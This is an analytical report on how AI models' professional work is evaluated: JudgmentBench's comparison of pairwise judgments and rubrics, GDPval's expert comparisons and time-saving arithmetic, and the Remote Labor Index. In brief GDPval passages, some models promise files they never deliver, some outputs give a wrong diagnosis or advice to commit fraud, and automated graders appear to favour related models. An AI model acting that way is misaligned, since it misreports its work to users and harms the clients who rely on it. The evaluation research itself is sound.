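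A transactional lawyer with more than 30 years' experience found the differences realistic. Yang and colleagues also asked another model, GPT-5.4, to pick the better output. It preferred excellent to good outputs in 69 of 100 pairs and good to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Some other ways of varying quality produced up to 90% agreement, but the researchers chose a subtler difference to avoid trivial comparisons.

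Of the 51 lawyers, 11 worked at two large US firms and took part pro bono, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40. Their median experience was ten years. For each task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared the three possible pairs, with no option to declare a tie. Lawyers alternated between the two methods from task to task, so none used both on the same task.

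| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments collected | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual success rate | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The individual success rate is the share of pairs in which the lawyer preferred the output from the higher level or gave it the higher rubric score. Tied scores count as half a success. The 12.7-point difference between the methods has a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 18.6 points.

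For each task, the rank correlation compares the intended order of the three levels with their order in the pooled judgments, which is based on Bradley–Terry strengths for comparisons and average scores for rubrics. If there are no ties, the correlation is 1 when the orders match, 0.5 when two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −1 when the order is reversed. Random orders average 0, so the rubrics' 0.150 is only slightly better than chance.

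Two common explanations for comparison's advantage, differences in rater severity and a larger number of judgments, don't apply here. Each lawyer who used the rubric on a task scored all three levels, so a lawyer's severity could not have changed the order of the levels. In *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, Benton and Gallacher ask whether comparison succeeds in education partly because of the number of judgments and the statistics applied to them. In JudgmentBench, the two methods had almost equal numbers of judgments.

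### How weak judgments add up

The lawyers' pooled comparisons produced a nearly perfect ranking even though individual lawyers went against the intended order a third of the time. Each pair of levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If 17 lawyers judged independently and each had a 66.9% chance of favouring the higher level, their majority would favour it about 93% of the time. If each had a 54.2% chance, their majority would favour it only about 64% of the time, and reaching 93% would take roughly 300 lawyers.

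The actual results were close to these figures for comparisons and somewhat worse for rubrics:

| Share of tasks ordered as intended | Pairwise comparison | Rubric scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Good above intermediate | 93% | 60% |
| Excellent above good | 83% | 53% |
| Excellent above intermediate | 97% | 57% |

With 30 tasks, none of the rubric results differs significantly from 50%. Collecting more rubric scores might not help. Yang and colleagues point out that the average converges on the ranking built into the rubric, which may not be the intended one.

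In a talk transcribed in Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), Yang notes that even judges who are right 51% of the time would produce a perfect ranking if enough of them judged independently. (At that rate, it takes about 5,500 judgments to have a 93% chance of a correct majority.) The rank correlation of 0.908 therefore depends on how many lawyers took part, so the 66.9% success rate, which doesn't, is the better guide to how reliable one lawyer's judgment is.

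Agreement between lawyers was also low. A lawyer's choice matched the majority of the other lawyers who had judged the same task and pair of levels in 66.2% of cases, and any two lawyers agreed only 55.3% of the time. This is close to the 55.7% (0.669² + 0.331²) expected if two people each independently favoured the higher level with probability 0.669. The lawyers thus seem to have agreed on little beyond a mild preference for the higher level. However, they usually saw different versions of the outputs, so some of their disagreement may reflect those differences.

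For the same reason, JudgmentBench can rank levels of quality but not individual outputs. Most outputs appeared in only two comparisons, and more than one lawyer judged the same pair only three times. With rubrics, more than one lawyer scored the same output 206 times, and inter-rater reliability was 0.442. The lawyers therefore agreed moderately on rubric scores, even though those scores barely followed the intended order. One possible reason is that the rubrics measured something real but different from what the prompts varied.

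### Longer documents

Outputs from higher levels were nearly always longer. A typical excellent output had twice as many words as the intermediate one for the same task. Someone who always picked the longer document, without reading either, would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept the excellent output from each original pair but had the model rewrite the weaker, "good" output to reverse the difference in length. If the excellent output had 1,400 words and the good one 1,000, the new good output had about 1,800. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but they preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones, so the longer document won more often despite its lower intended quality.

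The researchers estimate the effect of length with a simple model in which Q is the advantage due to everything except length and L is the advantage of being longer:

before = 50% + Q + L
after = 50% + Q − L

Half the difference between the two results gives L = 13.3 percentage points, which leaves Q = 7.0. So length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance. This estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 94%.

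For two documents of equal length, the model predicts that lawyers would choose the excellent one 57% of the time. At that rate, a majority of 17 independent lawyers would be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. The 57% is close to the 54.2% for rubric scoring, though the study has no rubric figure that balances for length.

The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Some of the length effect may also be legitimate, since a longer memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and 800 extra words may have improved a weaker output. In the original data, however, the size of the length difference had no clear effect. Lawyers preferred the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs closest in length and 65.7% of those furthest apart. If the extra words had mostly contained useful analysis, a larger difference should have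 mattered more. The lawyers may have noticed which document was longer and given it some credit just for its length.

The time the lawyers spent fits this explanation. The median comparison took 1.9 minutes, while the two documents typically differed in length by about 600 words, so many lawyers probably skimmed. *Comparative Judgement*, by the exam board AQA, questions whether skimming is a good way to judge an extended essay. Comparisons may save less time in other studies. In JudgmentBench, a lawyer read three documents to make three comparisons, but would have to read six if every pair contained two new documents.

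The results by experience are also a reason for caution. Lawyers with at least 20 years in practice matched the intended order in 55.7% of comparisons, while those with three years or less matched it in 74.6%. If the prompts had varied what experienced lawyers mean by quality, the experienced group should have matched it more often. But the groups contain only seven and three lawyers, so the difference could be due to chance.

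All eight models tested as automated graders also did better with comparisons than with rubrics. The most successful, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the intended order in 89% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. It may be an excellent judge of legal work, but it could also be rewarding length or recognising the style of a closely related model.

Length can also affect rubric scores and ordinary marks. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal answers, reports that human graders' marks rise with length, legal jargon and legible handwriting. Evaluators would therefore benefit from varying length independently of quality, whichever method they use.

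### Why the rubric scores were so uninformative

When the researchers compared outputs from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. In the rest, the higher level received more points only 53% to 57% of the time. Many of the ties may have occurred because, for tasks with documents attached, the model received the same ten passages from them at every level. A criterion that rewards mentioning a particular fact would then often be met at all three levels or at none.

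The rubrics may also have measured a different kind of quality from the one the prompts varied. Yang and colleagues examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and could match 67 to the six qualities in the prompt, mostly to completeness. A rubric that mainly checks whether a memo covers certain points will give little credit for handling an ambiguity well. Asked about this after the talk, Yang said experts had written the rubrics carefully, but a full answer would require testing the best possible rubrics against comparisons.

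Deductions had little effect on the human scores. Removing them raised the share of tasks on which lawyers' scores put excellent above intermediate from 57% to 63%, and the other two results changed by three points or less. They mattered much more when GPT-5.4 applied the rubrics:

| Level | Points awarded | Points deducted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 9.4 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| Good | 9.9 | 2.3 | 7.6 |
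| Excellent | 10.3 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The longer outputs earned more points but also lost more. If those deductions were justified, the "excellent" outputs were arguably no better than the others for a client who needs reliable work, and the rubric correctly ranked them no higher. The intended order reflects the quality the researchers asked the model for, which may differ from the quality it produced.

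Another weakness of rubrics is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the marks on individual criteria. A lawyer who admires a memo's style may give it credit for an exception it mentions only vaguely. Marks on different criteria then rise and fall together, so ten criteria provide much less information than ten independent ones would. Researchers have documented this effect in essay marking. JudgmentBench shows little sign of a strong halo, since a general preference for the longer outputs would have raised their marks on many criteria at once. Criteria that cover a specific fact probably leave less room for the effect than broad ones such as the "presentation" mark in the Outcome Alignment Score.

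### The case for rubrics

A rubric records why an output lost points. If an agent's memos repeatedly leave out filing deadlines, the marks for that criterion will show it, and the developer can fix the problem. A reviewer can also check a mark by looking for the deadline in the memo. A list of preferences allows neither unless the lawyers also write down their reasons. AQA similarly says that students may find it hard to appeal against an exam result if nobody can tell what the judges based their decisions on.

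Nagl argues for rubrics as the default in legal exams, partly because German law entitles candidates to the essential reasons for a grade. Pairwise preferences also don't give a candidate a grade that is independent of the other candidates. Nagl accepts that comparison ranked the outputs in JudgmentBench better but thinks the test favoured it. The prompts raised or lowered all six qualities together, whereas real legal answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to detect those differences. Yang and colleagues tested outputs that could be strong in some qualities and weak in others. Comparison still did better, with a success rate of 58% against 45% for rubrics, but GPT-5.4 made those judgments instead of lawyers.

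Marks seem to be more reliable when graders use a rubric. In a 1968 study that Nagl describes, 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and a single professor's marks had a reliability of only 0.58. In a German mock exam, the spread of marks for the same work was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a marking scheme and 2.94 with one. Lawyers can also agree fairly well on yes-or-no criteria. On a US legal research benchmark, two lawyers reached a kappa of 0.64.

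*PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used detailed rubrics for Chinese legal consultations, case analyses and documents, and three experts graded each response in a sample. According to Nagl's survey, the correlation between one expert's scores and the experts' mean was between 0.84 and 0.88. If that mean includes the expert's own scores, as seems likely, the correlation between two experts would be only about 0.56 to 0.66. The rubrics took about three hours of expert work per task.

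Even a careful rubric can give a high total to work that nobody should use. In a Polish study described in Nagl's survey, an automated grader was given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis for an exam, and it scored three model-written judgments between 85 and 90 out of 100. The examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores from 8 to 37.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to show people ranking professional work more accurately with a rubric than by comparison. The closest evidence for rubrics comes from automated grading. On 205 answers from four US law exams, GPT-5 tracked the professors' grades about as well whether it scored each answer with the professor's rubric or compared answers in pairs with the same rubric. The answers came from real students, so their quality varied naturally, and the rubrics came from the people who set the exams. Both differences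 from JudgmentBench could help explain why comparison had no advantage there.

Evaluators can also combine the two methods. *MENLO* (2025), which studied how natural AI responses sound in 47 languages, found that automated graders graded better when they scored each of two responses side by side with a rubric than when they scored one at a time. This helped more than showing the graders examples of marked responses. Yang and colleagues suggest that people could similarly read a rubric as guidance before choosing the better output. That might keep some of the speed of comparison while reminding lawyers to check the substance, but it needs testing with outputs of equal length.

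Some benchmark builders have already moved towards comparison. Guha (2026) argues in *LegalBench2* that much legal work is better or worse rather than right or wrong, and that experts can reasonably disagree about which version is better. The benchmark therefore collects preferences from several lawyers for each task, and Guha proposes ranking AI models separately for individual lawyers. Separate rankings would be more useful than a pooled one to a law firm partner choosing a tool for a particular team. They also need far more judgments from each lawyer, because other lawyers' preferences can't fill the gaps in one lawyer's ranking.

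A ranking of either kind doesn't show whether the best output is good enough to use. The win rates in JudgmentBench would be the same whether a client found all three levels ready to send or sent all three back. One way to give the ranking a reference point is to include a human professional's work among the outputs that raters compare (see "GDPval: professionals compare an agent's work with a colleague's").

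## GDPval: professionals compare an agent's work with a colleague's

In *GDPval*, a benchmark from OpenAI, experts compared each AI output with the one an experienced colleague had produced for the same task (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The result is a win, a tie or a loss against a professional, which is easier to interpret than a ranking of agents among themselves. It doesn't show whether anyone could use the output, but the researchers collected some extra data that help to answer that.

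The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and OpenAI has made 220 of them public, five per occupation. The occupations include lawyers, nurses, film editors and mechanical engineers. All involve working mostly on computers, and they come from nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done, and each task comes with a finished deliverable made by a human. In one, a concierge at a private golf club in Hawaii must turn a set of notes and screenshots into a branded PDF manual for booking members' lodgings. Each of the 220 public tasks takes a professional 404 minutes on average.

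The raters work in the same occupation as the task's author. They see the request, the reference files and the unlabelled outputs, then rank the outputs and explain their choice in writing. For the launch results, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's version. Each model therefore had nine comparisons per task and 1,980 in total.

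The comparison was only partly blind. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content, and they acknowledge that raters may have recognised some models. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. A rater who dislikes AI-written work, or is impressed by it, could therefore have let that opinion affect their ratings.

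### Scores at launch and since

Claude Opus 4.1 did best when GDPval launched, with experts rating 47.6% of its outputs as good as or better than the professional's. The first version of the paper described this as just over half the tasks, which Patwardhan and colleagues corrected to "just under half" in the version for a 2026 conference. Claude did especially well on layout and other visual qualities, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. The order of the two models therefore depended partly on how much weight raters gave to appearance.

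OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) gives three scores for each model, all from human experts:

| Model | Clear wins | Wins or ties | "No ties" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.5% | 38.8% | 37.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 70.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 74.1% | 67.6% |

The last column appears to show the results when raters had to pick a side, with the ties splitting roughly evenly. GPT-5.2 Thinking's headline score of 70.9% is 32 points higher than GPT-5's, but more than half of the increase comes from ties, which rose from 3% of comparisons to 21%. Its outputs may have been harder to tell apart from the professionals', or raters may have become more willing to call a tie. Either way, it lost only 29% of comparisons, so it won clearly more often than it lost. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, charts the win rate without ties by default and offers wins plus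 ties as an option, so GPT-5.2 Thinking can appear just below 50% on one chart and at 70.9% on another.

In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported wins or ties of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI had credited its December scores to "expert human judges", but in the main April results it didn't specify whether people or an automated grader had produced the scores, so the two sets may not be comparable. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, omits GDPval from its professional-work results.

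The testing company Artificial Analysis has published more recent scores on the same tasks. Its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1866 points, followed by Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. These are Elo ratings, which are Bradley–Terry strengths in different units. The leaderboard's summary doesn't attribute them to human experts. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 10 points means winning about 51% of comparisons, so the top three are practically level. The scale is anchored to another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600 points. Claude Opus 5.5's rating therefore implies that it would beat that model about 82% of the time, but doesn't show how often it would beat a professional.

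### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues report that experts agreed with each other 71% of the time (70.8% before rounding). A verdict counts as 1 if the expert preferred the model's output, 0 if the expert preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts' verdicts on the same output,

agreement = 1 − |first verdict − second verdict|

Two experts' verdicts score 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are opposite, and 0.5 if one expert chose a tie and the other had a preference. The researchers average these scores over all pairs of experts who judged the same output, and then over outputs.

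Chance alone would produce more than half of that agreement. Take GPT-5, with 35.5% wins, 3.3% ties and 61.2% losses. If two experts drew their verdicts independently in these proportions, they would give opposite verdicts 2 × 0.355 × 0.612 = 43.5% of the time. Ties against preferences would cost another 3.2 points, leaving a chance agreement of about 53%. The chance-corrected figure is then

(0.708 − 0.534) / (1 − 0.534) = 0.37

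This is only approximate, because the 70.8% covers all the models tested and chance agreement is higher for weak ones. GPT-4o won or tied 12.5% of its comparisons, so two experts judging at random in those proportions would agree about 78% of the time. That helps explain why the researchers found the highest agreement for the least capable models. If experts preferred the model's output in 30% of all comparisons, chance agreement would be 58% and the corrected figure would be 0.30. A plausible range for the corrected figure is therefore 0.3 to 0.4.

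GDPval describes Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha as "less directly applicable" because the experts' verdicts are ordinal. But weighted kappa and the ordinal form of alpha exist for such data, and the calculation above is essentially a weighted kappa. Reporting weighted kappa would have made the 71% easier to compare with other studies. In JudgmentBench, for example, two lawyers agreed 55% of the time on nearly evenly matched pairs, which is only slightly better than chance. GDPval's experts agreed more, possibly because many model outputs had obvious defects. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, for instance, often failed to provide files they had promised.

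### Nine comparisons on one task

If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, a score of 47.6% would have a standard error of at most √(0.25/1,980), or 1.1 points, and a 95% margin of ±2.2 points. But the nine comparisons on each task involve the same request, the same model and the same professional's deliverable. If that deliverable is weak, the model has an advantage in all nine. If the nine verdicts on a task were always identical, they would contain no more information than one, so the effective sample size would be 220 and the margin ±6.6 points.

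The design effect covers the cases between these two. It is the factor by which the shared task inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of comparisons per task and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same task. Dividing 1,980 by the design effect gives the number of independent comparisons that would be equally informative.

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent comparisons | 95% margin |
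|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,980 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1,100 | ±3.0 points |
| 0.25 | 3 | 660 | ±3.8 points |
| 0.35 | 3.8 | 521 | ±4.3 points |
| 1 | 9 | 220 | ±6.6 points |

The agreement figure gives a rough idea of ρ. A chance-corrected agreement of 0.3 to 0.4 is approximately the correlation between two experts' verdicts on the same output. But each comparison shares its output with only two of the other eight. The other six involve different attempts by the model, which may be better or worse, so ρ is probably somewhat lower, perhaps around 0.25. It could be higher if one expert judged several attempts at the same task, because that expert's dislike of the professional's version would affect all of those verdicts.

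With ρ = 0.25, the margin for a difference between two models is about ±5.4 points, and allowing for both models having done the same tasks would narrow it. Claude's 8.8-point lead over GPT-5 at launch is well outside that margin. GPT-5.5's 1.9-point lead over GPT-5.4 is within the margin for their difference, which would be about ±4 points with 1,980 comparisons per model, since margins are narrower for scores near 85%.

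The margin could be wider than ±6.6 points. The five tasks in an occupation may share raters, and a model that is poor at editing video will probably fail several of the film editors' tasks. If all the verdicts in an occupation moved together, the sample would effectively consist of 44 occupations and the margin would be ±14.8 points. That is an extreme case, but it shows why win rates for a single occupation, based on five tasks, deserve little confidence.

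The margin also depends on what the score is meant to describe. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for agreement by resampling the verdicts on each output while keeping the tasks fixed. These intervals show how much the result might change if other experts judged the same outputs. An estimate of how the model would do on similar tasks outside the benchmark must also include the variation between tasks, so it needs the wider margins above.

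### When to add tasks and when to add raters

Spreading a fixed number of comparisons over more tasks reduces the margin of error. With ρ = 0.25, doubling the comparisons on each of the 220 tasks from 9 to 18 reduces the margin only from ±3.8 to ±3.6 points, and even unlimited comparisons per task would leave it at ±3.3. Doubling the tasks to 440, with nine comparisons each, reduces it to ±2.7. The evaluator could also reach ±2.7 without extra comparisons by taking 660 tasks from the full set and collecting three comparisons on each.

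New tasks cost more than new comparisons, though. Someone has to write the task, do the work and have colleagues review it. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of comparisons per task is

m = √( (cost of a new task / cost of a comparison) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

Patwardhan and colleagues value the average professional deliverable at $361 and the time to review an output at $86. Each task in the full set also went through about five human reviews, so suppose that a new task costs as much as nine comparisons. With ρ = 0.25, the best number of comparisons per task is √(9 × 3), or about five. With ρ = 0.1, it is √(9 × 9) = 9, the number GDPval used. Once the tasks exist, the cost of creating them no longer matters, so it makes sense to use as many as possible.

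Extra raters help more when the evaluator is judging a particular output. If one expert's verdict has a reliability of 0.37, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.64 by the Spearman–Brown formula, which is still modest for deciding which of the model's manuals is good enough to print. Extra raters also help when a few people do most of the judging, because adding tasks doesn't average out one rater's taste in style.

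### From winning to saving time

An employer deciding whether to use an agent mainly wants to know how much work it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for a simple procedure in which a professional has the model do the task once, reviews the result and redoes the task from scratch if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, H the time a professional needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the output is good enough. The researchers use the win rate for w and define it as the share of outputs that experts rated better than the professional's. But their figure for GPT-5, 39.0%, seems to include ties, because it nearly equals the model's score for wins or ties (38.8%) and is well above its score for clear wins (35.5%).

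GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as a professional, so M is about 4.5 minutes. R is 109 minutes and H is 404:

time = 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

Dividing 404 by 360 gives a 1.12-fold speedup. This is far below the model's 90-fold advantage in speed because reviewing and redoing the work take up nearly all the time. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would slow a professional down, from 404 minutes to about 464. With GPT-5's working time, the procedure takes as long as working without the model when w is 28%.

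Review time also limits the saving. If every output were good enough, a task would still take 113.5 minutes, a 3.6-fold saving. With the same review and working times, GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% would give a 2.3-fold saving. At that score, a professional would spend 109 minutes per task reviewing and 61 redoing failed work, so faster reviewing would help more than a better win rate.

Several of the inputs are uncertain. The researchers measured R while experts compared outputs, including a professional's. A user of an agent has only one output to read, which takes less time, but errors may be harder to spot without another version to compare it with. The 404 minutes come from the task writers' estimates, which other experts checked. Elsewhere the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same tasks, which would raise the saving to 1.24. Professionals' work often needs review too, and adding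 109 minutes for this each time a professional does the task raises the saving from 1.12 to 1.20.

The calculation also multiplies two averages. This overstates the saving, because GPT-5 and the other models had lower win rates on longer tasks, which take the most time to redo. If half the tasks took 2 hours and half took about 11.5, the average would still be 404 minutes. If the model then won or tied 48% of the short tasks and 30% of the long ones, its average would still be 39%, but the saving would be only a factor of 1.05.

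The researchers also calculate the saving when a professional keeps asking for new attempts until one is good enough. For GPT-5 it is 1.39, assuming a 39% chance of success on every attempt at every task. In practice, a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. If its chance were 58% on half the tasks and 20% on the other half, unlimited attempts would give a saving of 1.06. But a sensible user would give up sooner on the hard tasks, and Patwardhan and colleagues note that users would also improve their instructions after a failure and review later attempts faster. The true figure could therefore be above or below 1.39.

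### Losing outputs that someone could still use

The "try once" calculation treats every loss as a failure, even when the output was only slightly worse than a colleague's. To find out how bad the losing outputs were, the researchers gave a sample of GPT-5's losses to other experts in the same occupations. These experts rated about 48% of the outputs "acceptable but subpar", meaning that someone could use the output although the professional's was better. They rated about 29% "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% "catastrophic". In the other 23% of cases, they thought the model's output was better than the professional's.

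If the 48% and the 23% both count as usable, so are 71% of the losing outputs. Adding them to the wins and ties gives

usable share = 0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71 = 0.82

The expected time falls to 113.5 + 0.18 × 404, or about 185 minutes, a speedup of roughly 2.2 times. The same outputs have a win rate of 39% and a usable share of 82%, so the estimated time saving depends heavily on which figure the evaluator puts into the formula.

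The 2.2-fold saving is an optimistic estimate. It assumes that an "acceptable" output needs no further work, that the sampled losses are typical of all losses, and that a reviewer can always recognise a usable output in 109 minutes. It also treats every win or tie as usable, although an output can match or beat a colleague's poor work and still be unusable.

Second experts rechecked only the losses, which creates a further bias. We can model a chance-corrected agreement of 0.37 as a second expert repeating the first verdict 37% of the time and otherwise picking one at random in the overall proportions. That expert would reverse 0.63 × 35.5%, or 22%, of the losses, close to the 23% the researchers found. The same expert would also reverse 0.63 × 61.2%, or 39%, of GPT-5's wins. If those reversed wins were bad as often as the losses that second experts confirmed (29 out of every 77), the usable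 share would drop from 82% to about 77% and the saving from 2.2 to 1.9, still far more than 1.12.

Rare catastrophic errors could cancel out the time saved. If 3% of losses are catastrophic, so are about 1.8% of all outputs, or one in 55. The paper's examples include a wrong diagnosis and advice to commit fraud. With a 2.2-fold saving, a professional gains about 200 hours over 55 tasks. If the reviewer missed the one catastrophic output among them and fixing it took more than 200 hours, the professional would have been better off without the model. With a 1.12-fold saving, the threshold is about 40 hours. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the consequences of such errors.

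The instructions in GDPval are also clearer than those many people receive at work. Experts considered 89% of the open tasks well specified. When the researchers shortened the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find particular data, GPT-5's win rate fell. Adding a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. Some of its losses came from faults such as black squares in PDFs, which a user could have prevented with better instructions.

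In their written reasons, experts mention factual errors in only 2% to 3% of outputs from each of the four models analysed. They mention missing content and poor formatting more often. The models may have made few factual errors, but experts may also have overlooked some, since a wrong figure in a spreadsheet is much harder to notice than a missing chart. An expert's acceptance of a usable-looking output also doesn't show that a paying client would accept it (see "The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?").

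### Automated graders as stand-ins for experts

At 109 minutes per comparison, 1,980 comparisons take almost 3,600 hours of expert time for each model, though experts probably judge later attempts at a task faster than the first. OpenAI therefore also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. The grader is given the request, the reference files, both outputs and a rubric that experts wrote and checked. It agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using human experts because they do not regard the grader as a full substitute.

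The 5-point gap is larger than it sounds, because chance would produce most of the agreement on both sides. With chance at 53%, the experts' agreement exceeds it by 17 points and the automated grader's by 12. An automated grader could also agree with experts more than 71% of the time. Suppose each output has a verdict most experts would favour, and each expert gives it with the same probability. Ignoring ties, two experts will agree 71% of the time if that probability is 82%. A grader that always gave the majority verdict would then agree with individual experts 82% of the time. By the same arithmetic, OpenAI's grader gives the majority verdict about 74% of the time.

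Systematic mistakes distort an average score more than random ones. If a grader wrongly favours a model in 8% of comparisons and wrongly penalises it in 3%, the model's win rate will be 5 points too high however many outputs the grader judges. OpenAI's grader agreed less with experts on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, and the researchers connect this to evidence that models often favour their own answers. Random mistakes also pull every score towards 50%. A grader that copied an expert's choice 70% of the time and otherwise chose at random would turn a true win rate of 85% into 74.5%.

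Evaluators can correct a systematic bias in the automated score by having experts judge a random sample of the outputs and adding the average difference between the experts' and the grader's verdicts. But when the grader agrees with experts only 66% of the time, the corrected score would be noisier than the experts' verdicts alone. Ignoring ties, a single expert's verdict has a variance of at most 0.25, while the difference between an expert's verdict and the grader's has a variance of up to 0.34. Agreement has to be above about 75% before this correction saves any expert time. Giving the automated verdicts less weight avoids the extra noise, but with a correlation of about 0.3 between the grader's and experts' verdicts, it reduces the number of expert comparisons needed by a tenth at most.

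The grader also could not handle 12 of the 220 tasks, including some that require internet access and three software tasks in languages other than Python, so the researchers excluded them. The grader had trouble with sounds other than speech, which limits its use for judging audio work.

Models have done worse at judging work whose value is less clear from the text. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. To check these scores, Baig and colleagues compared them with those of two other researchers, who had discussed the proposals separately. Agreement was 53% before discussion and 68% for preferences that researchers still held with strong confidence afterwards. Some disagreements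 were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread a proposal.

The final TASTE benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals, all rated with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement is 77% on all the pairs and 83% on the 50 for which another researcher had scored both proposals. Claude Fable 5, the best model in August 2026, chose the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, and nearly all the other models were within two standard errors of chance. Fable 5 covered 10 of the 27 percentage points between chance and human agreement, while GDPval's grader covered 12 of 17. TASTE is the easier test in one respect, since it keeps only pairs on which a researcher had a clear preference.

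The two results may differ because the kinds of work differ. A grader with a rubric can check whether a manual includes the required screenshots, but the value of a research proposal depends on what would happen if someone carried it out. Baig and colleagues also found signs that models give too much weight to how well a proposal answers the question in the prompt. When the two proposals came from different prompts, Fable 5 did better, at 69% on 74 pairs. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so more time might change both figures.

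Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance on TASTE, although Baig and colleagues note that they were among the leading models on general benchmarks for agents. A score from 92 pairs has a margin of about ±10 points, so the test is too small to rank the models. But these results give evaluators no reason to assume that a model that does professional work better will also judge it better.

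## The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept the work?

A win in GDPval means an expert preferred an agent's output to another expert's, but a client might have rejected both. In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released a benchmark in which raters decide whether a client would accept the work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. A year later the best result was 21%.

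The benchmark contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for paying clients. The researchers bought samples of past work from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. Each project consists of a brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished version. One brief asks for five short animations of a new pair of earbuds, and another for a browser game in which falling objects merge. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few large ones raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

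Raters study the brief and the freelancer's version, open the agent's files and give one of three marks:

1. The output doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's version, or is of much lower quality, so that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's version, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the freelancer's version.

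Marks of 2 and 3 count as acceptance, and the automation rate is the share of projects accepted. This rate measures quality and completion together, because a project counts as completed only if a rater finds the work good enough. A memo with a wrong answer should fail here, whereas under the Outcome Alignment Score it could still earn a respectable average for its layout and relevance.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project. They found that work could satisfy the criteria but fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. For example, a logo can have the right name, colours and file format and still look amateurish. They don't report how often this happened, so it is hard to tell how much worse the rubrics were. The overall judgment that replaced the rubrics takes only 11.4 minutes on average, partly because raters stop as soon as they find a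 flaw that makes the work unusable.

Raters also justify each mark in writing, which gives some of the detail a rubric would. From about 400 evaluations, the researchers found poor quality in 45.6% of outputs, missing parts in 35.7%, corrupted files in 17.6% and inconsistencies in 14.8%, such as a house that looks different in each view. Some outputs had more than one fault. The true percentages may be higher, since a rater who stops at the first fatal flaw won't record the others.

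Raters imagine how a reasonable client would judge the work, but no actual client took part. They are trained not to penalise an agent for minor flaws that the freelancer's version also has. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that we know little about how well raters adopt a client's view instead of judging superficial features. A real client would not have a professional's version to compare against, and might ask for changes before rejecting the work. A client might also be happy to pay $2 for a logo they would refuse at $200, and the agents' outputs cost an average of $2.34 to generate.

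### What the yes-or-no verdict discards

Merging marks 2 and 3 lost little information at launch, because agents rarely earned either. Mark 1 loses more, because it covers both an empty file and a nearly finished animation with one wrong caption that a client could fix in minutes.

The marks also leave no obvious place for work that is slightly worse than the freelancer's but good enough to use. A 1 is for work that a client would reject, and a 2 requires work as good as the freelancer's. In GDPval, a second group of experts considered nearly half of GPT-5's losing outputs acceptable but subpar. If raters for the Remote Labor Index give such work a 1, the automation rate understates how much of the agents' work a client could use. This probably made little difference when the index launched, because many faults were glaring, but it matters more as agents improve.

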